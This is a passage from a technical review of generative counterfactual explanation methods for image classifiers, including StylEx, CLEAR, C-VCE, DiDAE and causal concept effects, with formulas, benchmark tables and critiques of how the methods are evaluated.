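| Generator conditioned on the class | 94.2% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
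| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Cao and colleagues write that injection improves correctness without reducing similarity, but it increased the change in area by more than a third.

A test on galaxy photographs gives better evidence for injection. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data reached 81.1% accuracy. When edited pictures were added to its training set under their new labels, a full set of ordinary edits lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while edits with injection raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real data gave 85.3%. The injected edits therefore seem to resemble real members of the new class more closely than ordinary edits do. However, they also go further than needed to change the classifier's answer, so they show less precisely what changed it.

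LeapFactual needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients, so a person could take the classifier's place. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP to classify generated faces as smiling or not. The share of edits with the intended label rose from 70.6% after five leaps to 99.3% after 20. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, while random pairs of faces scored 0.555.

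The VAE or GAN still limits what the final picture can contain. Sevellec and colleagues avoid this limit by learning a flow directly from the pixels of one class to those of another. They use a VAE only during training, to pair each picture with a similar one from the other class. Both methods train their flow on the classifier's predictions, so a new classifier requires a new flow.

### SCE-LITE-HQ and ready-made generators

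Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, avoid training a generator altogether. They use Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM, a model of tissue images, for medical slides. At each step, the program estimates the clean latent representation from the noisy one, as FastDiME does with pixels, and decodes it into a picture. It then lowers the sum

β · (classification loss) + λ₁‖z_t − z₀‖₁ + λ₂‖z_t − z₀‖₂,

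where z₀ represents the original picture. A mask also restores the original latent values wherever the picture has barely changed. If the user wants a second explanation, another mask protects the regions that the first one altered, so the search has to find a different reason.

The classification loss comes from a substitute for the classifier. Zeid and Bender train a similar network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, and use blended pictures, softened labels and adversarial examples to make it respond more smoothly. In a test on blond hair, they measured how many of the edits that changed the original classifier's answer also changed a smoothed classifier's answer. The share was 44.4% when the original classifier's gradients guided the edits and 86.7% when the substitute's did. This probably overstates the benefit, because the smoothed classifier used to test the edits was trained similarly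 to the substitute.

An earlier method, SCE, uses the same kind of substitute but trains a diffusion model for each dataset. On the same measure, the ready-made generators did better than SCE on two of four tasks and worse on the other two. The largest gap was on the medical slides, where they scored 75.8% and SCE scored 95.3%.

Ready-made generators can also work at much higher resolution. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an edit that made someone blond also gave them blue eyes, which are strongly correlated with blond hair in the data. FastDiME did not reveal this because it worked on a smaller picture that had lost the detail. However, the blue eyes may come partly from Stable Diffusion, whose training data probably contains the same correlation.

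### Realistic pictures can still be adversarial

Some adversarial examples remain even when a generator produces every candidate image, because images on the data manifold can look entirely realistic and still fool a classifier. A flexible generator gives the search many ways to find them. Zaher and colleagues argue that the problem is how earlier methods measure distance. Pixel distances match human perception poorly, and distances based on an ordinary classifier's features have the same weaknesses as the classifier being explained.

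Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, measures distance with the internal features of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Instead of moving a single point, it adjusts a whole path of latent points z₀, z₁, …, z_T from the original picture to the edited one. It first minimises

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖hₖ(D(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(D(zᵢ))‖²,

where hₖ gives the robust network's activations at layer k, wₖ corrects for the size of the layer, and δt is 1/T. Because the differences are squared, one jump of 10 contributes 100 to the sum, while ten steps of 1 contribute 10. The best path therefore changes the picture gradually.

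At first, the path ends at a real picture of the desired class, such as a dog if the original shows a cat. Once the path is smooth, the program lets the endpoint move and adds a classification loss. At intervals, it searches the path for the picture closest to the original that the classifier assigns to the new class, and makes that the new endpoint. The dog gradually becomes more like the cat in pose and colouring, but the classifier still labels it a dog.

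Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four other latent search methods on animal faces. R-FID and R-LPIPS are versions of FID and LPIPS that use robust networks.

| Method | FID | R-FID | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search with a pixel penalty | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| Plain latent search | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Riemannian search, pixel distances | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 96% |
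| Riemannian search, classifier features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

The two Riemannian searches produce equally realistic images by FID but differ by almost ten points on R-FID. The search with a pixel penalty scores better than the plain latent search on FID but worse on R-FID. Ordinary FID evidently misses something, most likely adversarial detail. But the robust scores also favour the new method because it explicitly minimises changes in robust features. Zaher and colleagues used a separate robust network for one of their distance measures, which makes that comparison fairer, but two robust networks are probably sensitive to many of the same features.

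The plain latent search, which is the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, produced the edits furthest from the original images in these experiments. It has no penalty for distance from the original. The experiments also used a GAN, for which the proofs require stronger assumptions.

### CLEAR: when the classifier and generator disagree

During guided generation, the generator moves the picture towards realistic images while the classifier pushes it towards a class, and the two directions can conflict. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) weakens only the part of the classifier's push that opposes the generator.

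CLEAR uses a ready-made flow-matching model, which gives an explicit velocity v at each step. Let u be the classifier's push. CLEAR splits it into a part along v and a part perpendicular to v:

u_∥ = (u·v / ‖v‖²) v and u_⊥ = u − u_∥.

If u·v is negative, the two conflict, and CLEAR replaces the push with

û = u_⊥ + (1 − β)u_∥, where β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, let v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.32, so β is 0.63 and û is about (−0.37, 3). CLEAR keeps all of the perpendicular part of u and about a third of the opposing part. Once the angle reaches 120 degrees, it removes the opposing part entirely. CLEAR also limits the size of the classifier's push so that it doesn't outweigh the generator's.

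For edits that add or remove a smile, keeping all of the opposing part gave an FID of 4.47 and a flip rate of 99.7%. Removing all of it gave 3.66 and 95.6%, while CLEAR's partial removal gave 2.18 and 99.6%. Some conflict with the generator is therefore necessary to change the class, so it is not always a mistake by the classifier. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part.

CLEAR normally starts from a mixture of 60% photograph and 40% noise. Raising the photograph's share to 80% lowered the flip rate to 86.4%. Reducing the share to 40% raised the flip rate to 99.9% but worsened the FID to 5.42.

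CLEAR also deals with the VAE's reconstruction error. It uses Grad-CAM to find the regions most relevant to the new class, allows edits only around them, and copies every other pixel from the original photograph. Without the copying, the background changed slightly and the FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52. Some of the improvement may come simply from keeping more original pixels. Shrinking the initial selection from 5% to 3% of pixels improved the FID to 2.12, but the flip rate dropped to 88.0%.

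With its usual settings, CLEAR had the best FID of the methods tested for both smiles and age. It ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest pixel-based method in the speed test, and 58 times as fast as DiME. CLEAR had more difficulty with larger changes, such as turning horses into zebras and back. On that task RCSB, a pixel-based method that confines edits to a region, had a better FID (8.0 against CLEAR's 24.3) but a lower flip rate (94.7% against 99.9%).

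Copying pixels guarantees that the background stays unchanged, but as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the mask is in the right place. If Grad-CAM misses a region that the classifier relies on, the edit can't reveal it. The mask also controls only where the image changes, so an edit around the mouth could add both a smile and lipstick.

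## How can a method change one feature at a time?

If an edit adds both a smile and lipstick, the viewer can't tell which one changed the classifier's answer. Since 2021, researchers have developed methods that try to change one feature and leave the rest alone. The resulting pictures are easier to interpret, but they often change the answer less reliably, because a classifier that relies on several features may give the same answer when only one of them changes.

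### Why the shortest route mixes features

Suppose a classifier detects blond hair with a linear score that has a weight of 0.8 for hair colour, 0.4 for makeup and 0.4 for a feminine appearance. A photograph scores s = −0.96, and a score above zero means "blond". The shortest change that brings the score to zero is

δ = −s · w / ‖w‖² = 0.96 × (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) / 0.96 = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4).

The shortest step, 0.98, changes all three features, although changing hair colour alone would have been enough. Changing only the hair takes a step of 1.2, which is 22% longer, so a search that penalises squared distance selects the mixture. Penalising the sum of absolute changes would select the hair-only change, with a sum of 1.2 against 1.6 for the mixture, but only if each axis corresponds to one feature. In most latent spaces, moving along one axis changes several features.

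In CelebA, the label "blond hair" occurs together with "female", "heavy makeup" and "attractive". Bender and colleagues tested a diffusion autoencoder (DAE), a generator that edits every photograph in the same direction, straight across the classifier's boundary. For a blond-hair classifier, one edit changed hair colour, makeup and apparent sex at once, and a second attempt on the same photograph gave the same result.

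*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the ideal alternative, in which each edited picture would change a single concept and a set of them would together reveal every feature the classifier relies on.

### StylEx: single coordinates of a GAN

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which builds on a GAN called StyleGAN2. Numbers called style coordinates control each layer of StyleGAN2's generator, and earlier researchers had found that one coordinate often controls one attribute of the image.

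A GAN that learns only from images may leave out details that matter to the classifier. When Lang and colleagues trained one on retina photographs without involving the classifier, it generated only retinas that the classifier called healthy. StylEx therefore includes the classifier C in the training. An encoder E converts a photograph x into a latent representation, and the generator G reconstructs the photograph from that representation and the classifier's output:

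x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).

The training loss has four parts:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The first is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic images, and the second keeps the generator's response to its latent numbers smooth. L_rec penalises differences between x′ and x in their pixels, LPIPS and latent representations. The last part is new:

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

The loss is zero when the classifier gives the reconstruction the same probabilities as the photograph. If a retina photograph gets a 90% probability of disease and its reconstruction gets 50%, the loss is 0.51. To reduce the loss, the generator has to learn the small marks that the classifier responds to.

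A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class, such as "dog":

1. Take photographs that the classifier assigns to another class. Move each style coordinate up and then down, one at a time, and record how much the "dog" score rises.
2. Average the rises over the photographs. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average in both directions, since its effect is inconsistent.
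3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, and set aside the photographs whose scores it raised by more than a threshold.
4. Repeat with the remaining photographs until none are left or the list is long enough.

Setting photographs aside in the third step leads the search to coordinates that matter for different animals, rather than mostly ones that work on the same few.

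To explain one photograph, the program can test each listed coordinate separately and show those with the largest effects. It can also add changes one at a time, keeping each one and choosing the next most effective, until the classifier's answer changes. For one diseased leaf, three changes each had a small effect alone but together changed the answer to "healthy".

Lang and colleagues measured how often up to ten coordinates were enough to change the answer, using 1,000 random images for each classifier:

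| Classifier | Coordinates that differ most between classes, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Apparent age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The methods in the first two columns use the same kind of GAN but select coordinates differently. The first picks those whose values differ most between the classes, and AttFind picks those that change the classifier's score. The difference between the two methods is very large for faces, so many coordinates that correlate with a class have little influence on the classifier. Including the classifier in the GAN's training hardly helps with faces but is essential for retinas.

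Cats and dogs differ in many ways, so changing ten coordinates was not enough to change the classifier's answer for most images. It took 40 to change it for 94% of them. StylEx shows the effect of each coordinate separately, but an explanation that needs 40 changes is much closer to replacing the animal than to identifying one missing feature.

AttFind can also change a coordinate in either direction. It may enlarge a cat's pupils or shrink them, and it has no rule for which change counts as an addition. Its explanations are therefore counterfactuals, and a user who wanted pertinent negatives would have to decide for each coordinate which direction adds something.

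Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, warn that the method explains the classifier, not reality. For example, opening the animal's mouth makes the classifier more likely to label the image "dog", but this may only be because dogs had open mouths more often in the training photographs.

### C-VCE: switches for named concepts

Someone has to look at what a StylEx coordinate does before naming it, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses concepts that are named in advance. The model predicts a list of these labelled concepts from the image, ĉ = g(x), and then predicts the class from that list alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). A user can overwrite one concept and see whether the predicted class changes, but an ordinary bottleneck model can't generate an image showing that change.

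Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE (concept-based visual counterfactual explanations), puts a bottleneck inside a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the first half of the network turns the noisy latent image x_t into an internal vector. A small classifier uses this vector to predict the probability of each concept, such as "smiling" or "young". Another component combines these probabilities with the vector, and the second half of the network predicts the noise to remove. The network learns to predict both the noise and the concepts.

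To request a smile, the user replaces the predicted concepts c with a list c′ in which "smiling" is 1. The program predicts the noise with each list and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(c′) − w · ε(c).

With w = 3, this equals ε(c) + 4 × [ε(c′) − ε(c)], so the switch has four times its normal effect.

This could also change the rest of the face, so Oueslati and colleagues add a term that pulls the image back towards the original x̂:

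ε_near = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x̂) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

This term is the noise that separates the current latent image from the original, so removing it leads back to the original. It comes from multiplying two probability distributions, one for images with the requested concepts and one for images near x̂, which is equivalent to adding their noise predictions. But the term's denominator approaches zero as the image becomes clean, and the pull towards the original would then undo the edit.

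A mask M solves this problem. At each step, the program estimates the clean latent image and computes how strongly each location affects the probability of the requested concept. M is 1 where this gradient is more than a tenth of its largest size, and 0 elsewhere. The program then uses

M · ε̂ + (1 − M) · ε_near.

The final method therefore applies only one of the two terms at each location. The concept switches determine the image inside the mask, and the image outside the mask returns to the original. As in CLEAR, the mask controls only where the image changes.

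Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works in a compressed latent space, by adding smiles to CelebA faces:

| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Pixel change (sum of absolute differences, scaled) | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Identity preserved | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Face detector fails | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| FID computed on local windows | 11.65 | 11.42 |

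C-VCE changed 31% less of the picture, but its flip rate was slightly lower. The difference in realism was small at these settings and grew with stronger edits. When L-DVCE's flip rate approached 100%, its FID rose above 24, and some of the smiles it produced had glowing teeth.

Giving each feature its own switch does not guarantee that the switch will change that feature and nothing else. When Oueslati and colleagues switched on "beard" for women, C-VCE changed the classifier's answer for only 1.3% of the pictures. L-DVCE changed it for 74.8% by pasting facial hair onto the faces. CelebA contains hardly any women with beards, so C-VCE had learned to suppress the combination. Switching on "male" also removed makeup, but left long hair unchanged.

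C-VCE also can't directly explain an existing classifier, because its switches control a concept predictor built into the generator and trained with it. A separate classifier measures the flip rate, and the paper's overview of the method suggests that one also supplies the mask's gradients, but it doesn't determine which concept changes.

Even for the built-in model, the CelebA edits explain little. The training loss has no term for a class predicted from the concepts. The experiments also switch on the same attribute that the flip rate then tests, a circularity that Luss and colleagues avoided by leaving smiling out of their attributes. A more informative test would switch on "high cheekbones" and check whether a classifier then predicts "smiling".

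### DiDAE: one direction in a foundation model

Bender and colleagues can explain an existing classifier with their Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE). It starts from a foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that other researchers have already trained on a broad collection of images. This network stays frozen and turns a photograph into a vector z. A dictionary then describes the vector as

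z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …,

where z̄ is the average vector, each v is a direction of length 1, and each coefficient c is the amount of that direction in the photograph.

The dictionary can come from three sources. If the images have attribute labels, a method called orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible:

minimise ‖ZΩ − S‖², with ΩᵀΩ = I.

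Each row of Z is an image's vector with the average subtracted, each row of S holds that image's labels, and the columns of Ω are the directions. Solving for Ω takes one matrix calculation. Without labels, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. On synthetic pictures of squares, SVD separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed horizontal and vertical position. The third source of directions is a sparse autoencoder.

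An edit changes a single coefficient from c_k to c′_k:

z′ = z + δ_k v_k, where δ_k = c′_k − c_k.

A diffusion decoder then generates the image from z′, without gradients or repeated search. To keep the person and the pose the same, the program records the noise the decoder would need at each step to reproduce the photograph from z, then replays this noise with z′. If z′ equals z, the decoder reproduces the photograph almost exactly, which avoids much of the reconstruction error that affects GANs.

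A sparse dictionary also has a value that can plausibly mean "absent", which pixels lack. That value is zero, because most coefficients are zero for any given picture, and raising a coefficient from zero adds a feature. Bender and colleagues' explanations can include removals as well as additions, because their program raises or lowers a coefficient depending on which moves the picture towards the other class.

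### How far to move

To choose the direction of the edit, the program approximates the classifier with a linear score, P(z) = wᵀz + b. Moving along v_k changes this score by δ_k wᵀv_k, and the step that reaches the boundary is

δ*_k = −P(z) / (wᵀv_k).

The program moves the coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, rather than stopping at the decision boundary. Suppose the score is −2 and each unit along v_k raises it by 0.5, so the boundary is 4 units away. If the coefficient is 1 and the highest validation value is 6, the edit moves it 5 units and the score becomes 0.5. If the highest value is 4, the edit moves it only 3 units, the score becomes −0.5, and the linear model predicts no change of class.

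The earlier version of the method, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), had no such limit. To explain a classifier, it reversed the score exactly, which in this example means moving 8 units to reach +2. If the direction raised the score by only 0.01 per unit, the method would have moved 400 units. The newer limit keeps each coefficient within its observed range, but the combination of coefficients can still be unrealistic. For example, the coefficients for blond hair and a beard might each be normal, even if no training photograph has both.

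Moving to the limit can also make the edit larger than necessary. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) gives an example from a related method, which edits microscope images of tissue along concepts from a sparse autoencoder. In one region, raising the strength of the edit from zero to 40% increased the probability of the target class from 0.021 to 0.999, and the concept's activation from 0 to 2.29. At full strength, the activation reached 6.33, but the classifier's output hardly changed. A viewer who saw only the strongest edit would overestimate how much of the concept was needed to change the classifier's output.

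### Clearer edits, fewer flips

Bender and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs chosen so that hair colour and sex went together 98% of the time. The classifier learned to use both. They then compared DiDAE with the single-direction DAE and with SCE, the strongest gradient-based method in their tests:

| Measure | DAE | SCE | DiDAE |
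|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flips | 53.6% | 96.5% | 58.9% |
| Diversity | 0.0% | 22.8% | 71.8% |
| Sparsity | 20.8% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
| Edits per second | 15.6 | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Error removed by retraining | 5.0% | 23.4% | 35.5% |

A confirmed flip changes the answers of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. Diversity is zero when two edits of the same photograph change blondness and maleness in the same proportions, and 100% when the two changes are perpendicular. Sparsity measures how far an edit is confined to one of these attributes. If blondness changes by a and maleness by b, it equals

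(√2 − (|a| + |b|) / √(a² + b²)) / (√2 − 1).

The score is 100% if only one attribute changes and 0% if both change equally. DiDAE's score of 61.1% corresponds to an edit in which the second attribute changes about 18% as much as the first. DAE's score of 20.8% corresponds to one in which it changes about 46% as much.

These scores are somewhat biased towards DiDAE. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the network that measures blondness and maleness learned from the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary. The network also measures only these two attributes, so an edit that added makeup along with blond hair could still get a perfect score.

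DiDAE flips far fewer answers than SCE, partly because it changes one feature at a time. If the classifier relies about equally on hair and sex, making a dark-haired man blond leaves his sex as evidence against "blond". Bender and colleagues compare the outcome to a coin toss. SCE often flips answers by adding masks and textures to faces. These can fool the second network too, so a confirmed flip is not always a meaningful edit.

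The last row of the table is harder to inflate with meaningless edits, because it measures accuracy on real photographs after retraining. In January, Bender and Morik reported 20.4% for DiDAE on this task, slightly behind SCE's 23.4%. The improvement since then seems to come mostly from reproducing the photograph more exactly. In one run with the new limit but the old reproduction method, the figure was 21.3%, and switching to the new method raised it to 32.7%. SCE is still ahead of DiDAE on the synthetic squares, at 90.6% against 77.0%.

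### Checking the decoded picture

A linear approximation may predict a flip that doesn't happen in the real classifier, so the October version adds a check and uses it to find the directions that matter most to a classifier.

The program first fits the linear score with a penalty that sets most directions' weights to zero, leaving a short list of candidates. It then edits each image along each candidate direction and counts three kinds of flips. A latent flip is an edit that crosses the boundary of the linear score. An ambient flip is one where the decoded image also changes the real classifier's prediction. A verified flip is an ambient flip that passes a further check, in which the program runs the decoded image through the foundation model again and confirms that the intended coefficient moved in the intended direction. The program ranks directions by their number of verified flips.

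Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats with a known shortcut. They had trained it only on images in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats did not, as measured by one direction of a public dictionary. That direction ranked first, with 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second most latent flips, 309, and would have looked like an important feature without the full check, which only four of those flips passed.

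This test shows that the ranking can recover a shortcut that corresponds closely to a dictionary direction. It is weaker evidence that the ranking can recover shortcuts that no single direction represents, because the researchers used the same direction to create the shortcut and to find it.

The check also doesn't show that only one feature changed. In a sparse dictionary, two directions of length 1 might have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving a vector 5 units along one would then also move it 3 units along the other. The edit would pass if the intended coefficient rose, however much the other one changed. Bender and colleagues used a stricter rule for synthetic pictures of three-digit numbers. They displayed an edit only if exactly the chosen coefficient switched off when they encoded the result again. Applying that rule to photographs would give better evidence of single-feature edits,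 though probably far fewer edits would pass.

### Freight cars and the "tracks" direction

Their most realistic example is a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. It is a linear layer on top of DINOv3, an image foundation model, and was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs without a planted shortcut. The researchers used the public CLIP dictionary of 6,144 directions, so they didn't train a new dictionary or generator for this classifier.

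Choosing the most active direction would have selected "trains", which is present in both classes and doesn't help distinguish them. Only four directions had any verified flips. "Bin" came first, followed by "tracks", which had 40, and "graffiti". Earlier researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks shortcut was new.

The edited pictures showed what the three misnamed directions change. The "bin" and "travelling" directions changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for its class. The "tracks" direction produced a central view down a receding track, rather than just adding rails. Often no car was left in the picture, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car.

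This is a useful discovery about the classifier but a poor example of changing one feature. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that these edits often recompose the whole scene. They suspect that ImageNet photographs form many separate clusters, so an edit may have to jump from one kind of scene to another, but they haven't tested this explanation.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether edited pictures help to identify what a direction means. For each of 1,000 directions per setting, GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which of two similar photographs activated the direction more. With DINOv3 features of birds, it was right 62.8% of the time when it had only a written description, and 66.3% when it had the most strongly activating photographs. Adding edited pictures to those photographs raised accuracy to 68.2%, while adding weakly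 activating photographs instead raised it to 73.0%. All three kinds of pictures together gave 74.8%. Edits add some information, but ordinary photographs that lack the feature add more. On ImageNet with the same model, adding edits to the strongly activating photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, so edits may help least with varied scenes like those in the freight car example.

### Repairing the classifier

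Bender and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut. The paper's first author compared pictures before and after each edit and marked the directions that should not affect the class. The program edited pictures along those directions and added them to the training data under their original labels. For example, a picture of a passenger car edited along "tracks" kept the label "passenger car", so that the classifier would learn to ignore the change. Some of these edited pictures may not have shown a car.

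The researchers divided the test images into four groups (freight and passenger cars, with and without tracks) and averaged the accuracy across them. One round of retraining raised this average from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error.

That improvement is too small to show much. The test set has only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier got one wrong in each group. Correcting the one misclassified freight car would raise that group's accuracy by 3.6 points and the overall average by 0.9, which is more than the reported improvement.

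The fireboat experiment gives better evidence that the repair works. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, and most of the improvement was on images without a water jet, where the shortcut should have caused errors. Accuracy on those images rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on images with a water jet rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

### When one direction is not enough

In a large dictionary, changing a single coefficient within its observed range often isn't enough to move an image across the classifier's decision boundary. Bender and colleagues therefore changed two coefficients at once for a classifier of crocodiles and lizards, lowering one to its minimum and raising the other to its maximum. One such edit replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the animal unchanged. The edited image is easy to understand, but it can't show whether the classifier responded to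 the missing rocks or the added grass. A contrastive explanation would need to separate these two changes, since only the grass is a pertinent negative.

A single concept can also be spread over several directions. Bender and colleagues removed the direction for sex from CLIP's vectors and retrained a linear blond-hair classifier on what remained. This removed 22.6% of the classifier's error, while retraining on edited pictures removed 70.6%. They attribute the difference to redundancy in the foundation model, where other directions still carried information about sex. An edit along one direction may therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the classifier relies on the concept, so a lack of verified flips doesn't rule out that the classifier uses that direction.

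## What does an edit explain when adding one feature changes others?

Features of real images depend on each other, so it isn't obvious that an edit should change only one. For example, a smile raises the cheeks, and age turns hair grey. If an edit adds a smile but leaves the cheeks where they were, any change in the classifier's output must come from the mouth, but hardly any real face looks like that. If the cheeks rise too, the face looks natural, but the viewer can't tell whether the mouth or the cheeks changed the output.

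### Three ways to add a smile

An isolated edit adds the smile and holds every other feature fixed. A causal edit adds the smile and its effects, such as raised cheeks. A correlated edit adds the smile and whatever usually accompanies it in the data, including features that smiling does not cause.

The three can give very different answers about the same classifier. Suppose an invented classifier gives every face a 10% probability of being "friendly" and adds points for three features:

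| Feature | Points added | Unsmiling faces that have it | Smiling faces that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling mouth | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Raised cheekbones | 40 | 10% | 90% |
| Lipstick | 30 | 20% | 70% |

Smiling causes the difference in cheekbones. The difference in lipstick arises only because the women in this collection smile more often than the men.

An isolated edit raises the probability by 10 points. A causal edit also raises the share of faces with raised cheekbones by 80 percentage points, which adds 0.8 × 40 = 32 points on average, for a total of 42. A correlated edit adds another 0.5 × 30 = 15 points for lipstick, for a total of 57. All three figures are correct, but anyone who reads 57 as the effect of smiling wrongly includes the 15 points from lipstick.

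### Interventions

To tell a causal edit from a correlated one, we need to know which features cause which. A causal graph records this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(smile = 1), sets a feature to a chosen value and removes the arrows that lead into that feature. The feature's effects still change in response, but its causes don't.

Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, use moustaches to explain the difference between selecting images that have a feature and setting that feature. Sex influences whether a person has a moustache, so the causal graph has an arrow from sex to moustache. Selecting the photographs that show a moustache gives almost only men. Setting the feature, written do(moustache = 1), gives men and women in their original proportions, all with moustaches. Their GAN could generate women with moustaches, although the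 training data contained no examples.

Generators differ in which of these edits they perform. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020), one model added moustaches to images of women and kept them female, while an ordinary conditional VAE also changed the women into men. Anyone using the conditional VAE to test the effect of a moustache would also be testing the effect of sex.

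*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that changes sex deliberately. It keeps every arrow in the causal graph and traces a requested change back to its causes. To give an elderly woman a beard, it changes her sex, leaves her age alone, and lets baldness increase because old men are often bald. The picture is plausible, but it mainly shows what kind of person has a beard. This fits the paper's stated aim of explaining the real features rather than a model's prediction.

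### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = average of f(x) under do(C = 1) − average of f(x) under do(C = 0).

Their model leaves all other concepts unchanged, so this measures the effect of editing one concept alone. In the invented example, the effect of smiling would be 10 points.

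To test their estimates, they drew pictures of a single bar and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, while varying how strongly colour correlated with direction. Since they had drawn the bars, they could recolour them and measure the exact effect of colour. They also trained networks to tell women from men, using CelebA faces in which they controlled the share of blonde people. They couldn't measure the exact effect of hair colour in these photos, so they approximated it using StarGAN, a GAN that can recolour hair.

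They made their own estimates with a VAE that takes the concept as a separate input. One version flips the concept for random latent values, and the other flips it for the latent values of a real picture. They compared these estimates with the plain difference in average score between pictures with and without the concept, and with TCAV, which uses concept activation vectors.

| Training data | Exact effect (StarGAN for faces) | VAE, random values | VAE, real pictures | Plain difference | TCAV |
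|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red: 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Blonde: 60% of women, 40% of men | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde: 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network did not use colour. The plain difference is still 0.21 because about 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. The TCAV scores are harder to compare because they give the share of pictures whose class score would rise at all after a small step towards the concept. A score of 1.00 therefore does not necessarily mean a large effect.

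Only the version that starts from real pictures can explain a single photograph. For the bars, its estimate was about half the true effect in the second row and a tenth in the third. Its estimates for faces agreed well with StarGAN's, but StarGAN is also a learned generator and could make similar mistakes. Goyal and colleagues warn that their VAE may itself confuse concepts, for instance by generating cars when it should generate bicycles.

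### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect of 0.3 could mean that the answer changed for 30% of the pictures, or that every score rose by 0.3 and no answer changed. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, count changed answers instead. For an attribute A and a classifier that answers yes or no, they define

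necessity = P(removing A changes the answer to no, given that A is present and the answer is yes)

sufficiency = P(adding A changes the answer to yes, given that A is absent and the answer is no).

Sufficiency is close to the share of pictures for which A alone would be a pertinent negative.

In one study, researchers trained a network to shift the latent representation of a StyleGAN2 face towards any requested attributes, then tested an attractiveness classifier on 200 generated faces. Adding heavy makeup or youth was most likely to change the label from "unattractive" to "attractive", and adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse.

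The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, but editing one can change others. Training penalised the network for missing the requested attributes and for moving far from the original, but left the other attributes free to change. Alipour and colleagues present the extra changes as a sign of realism. These changes also make the edits correlated, so part of the score for makeup may be due to youth or sex. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the attributes' effects well and propose learning a causal model.

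### Making a young woman old

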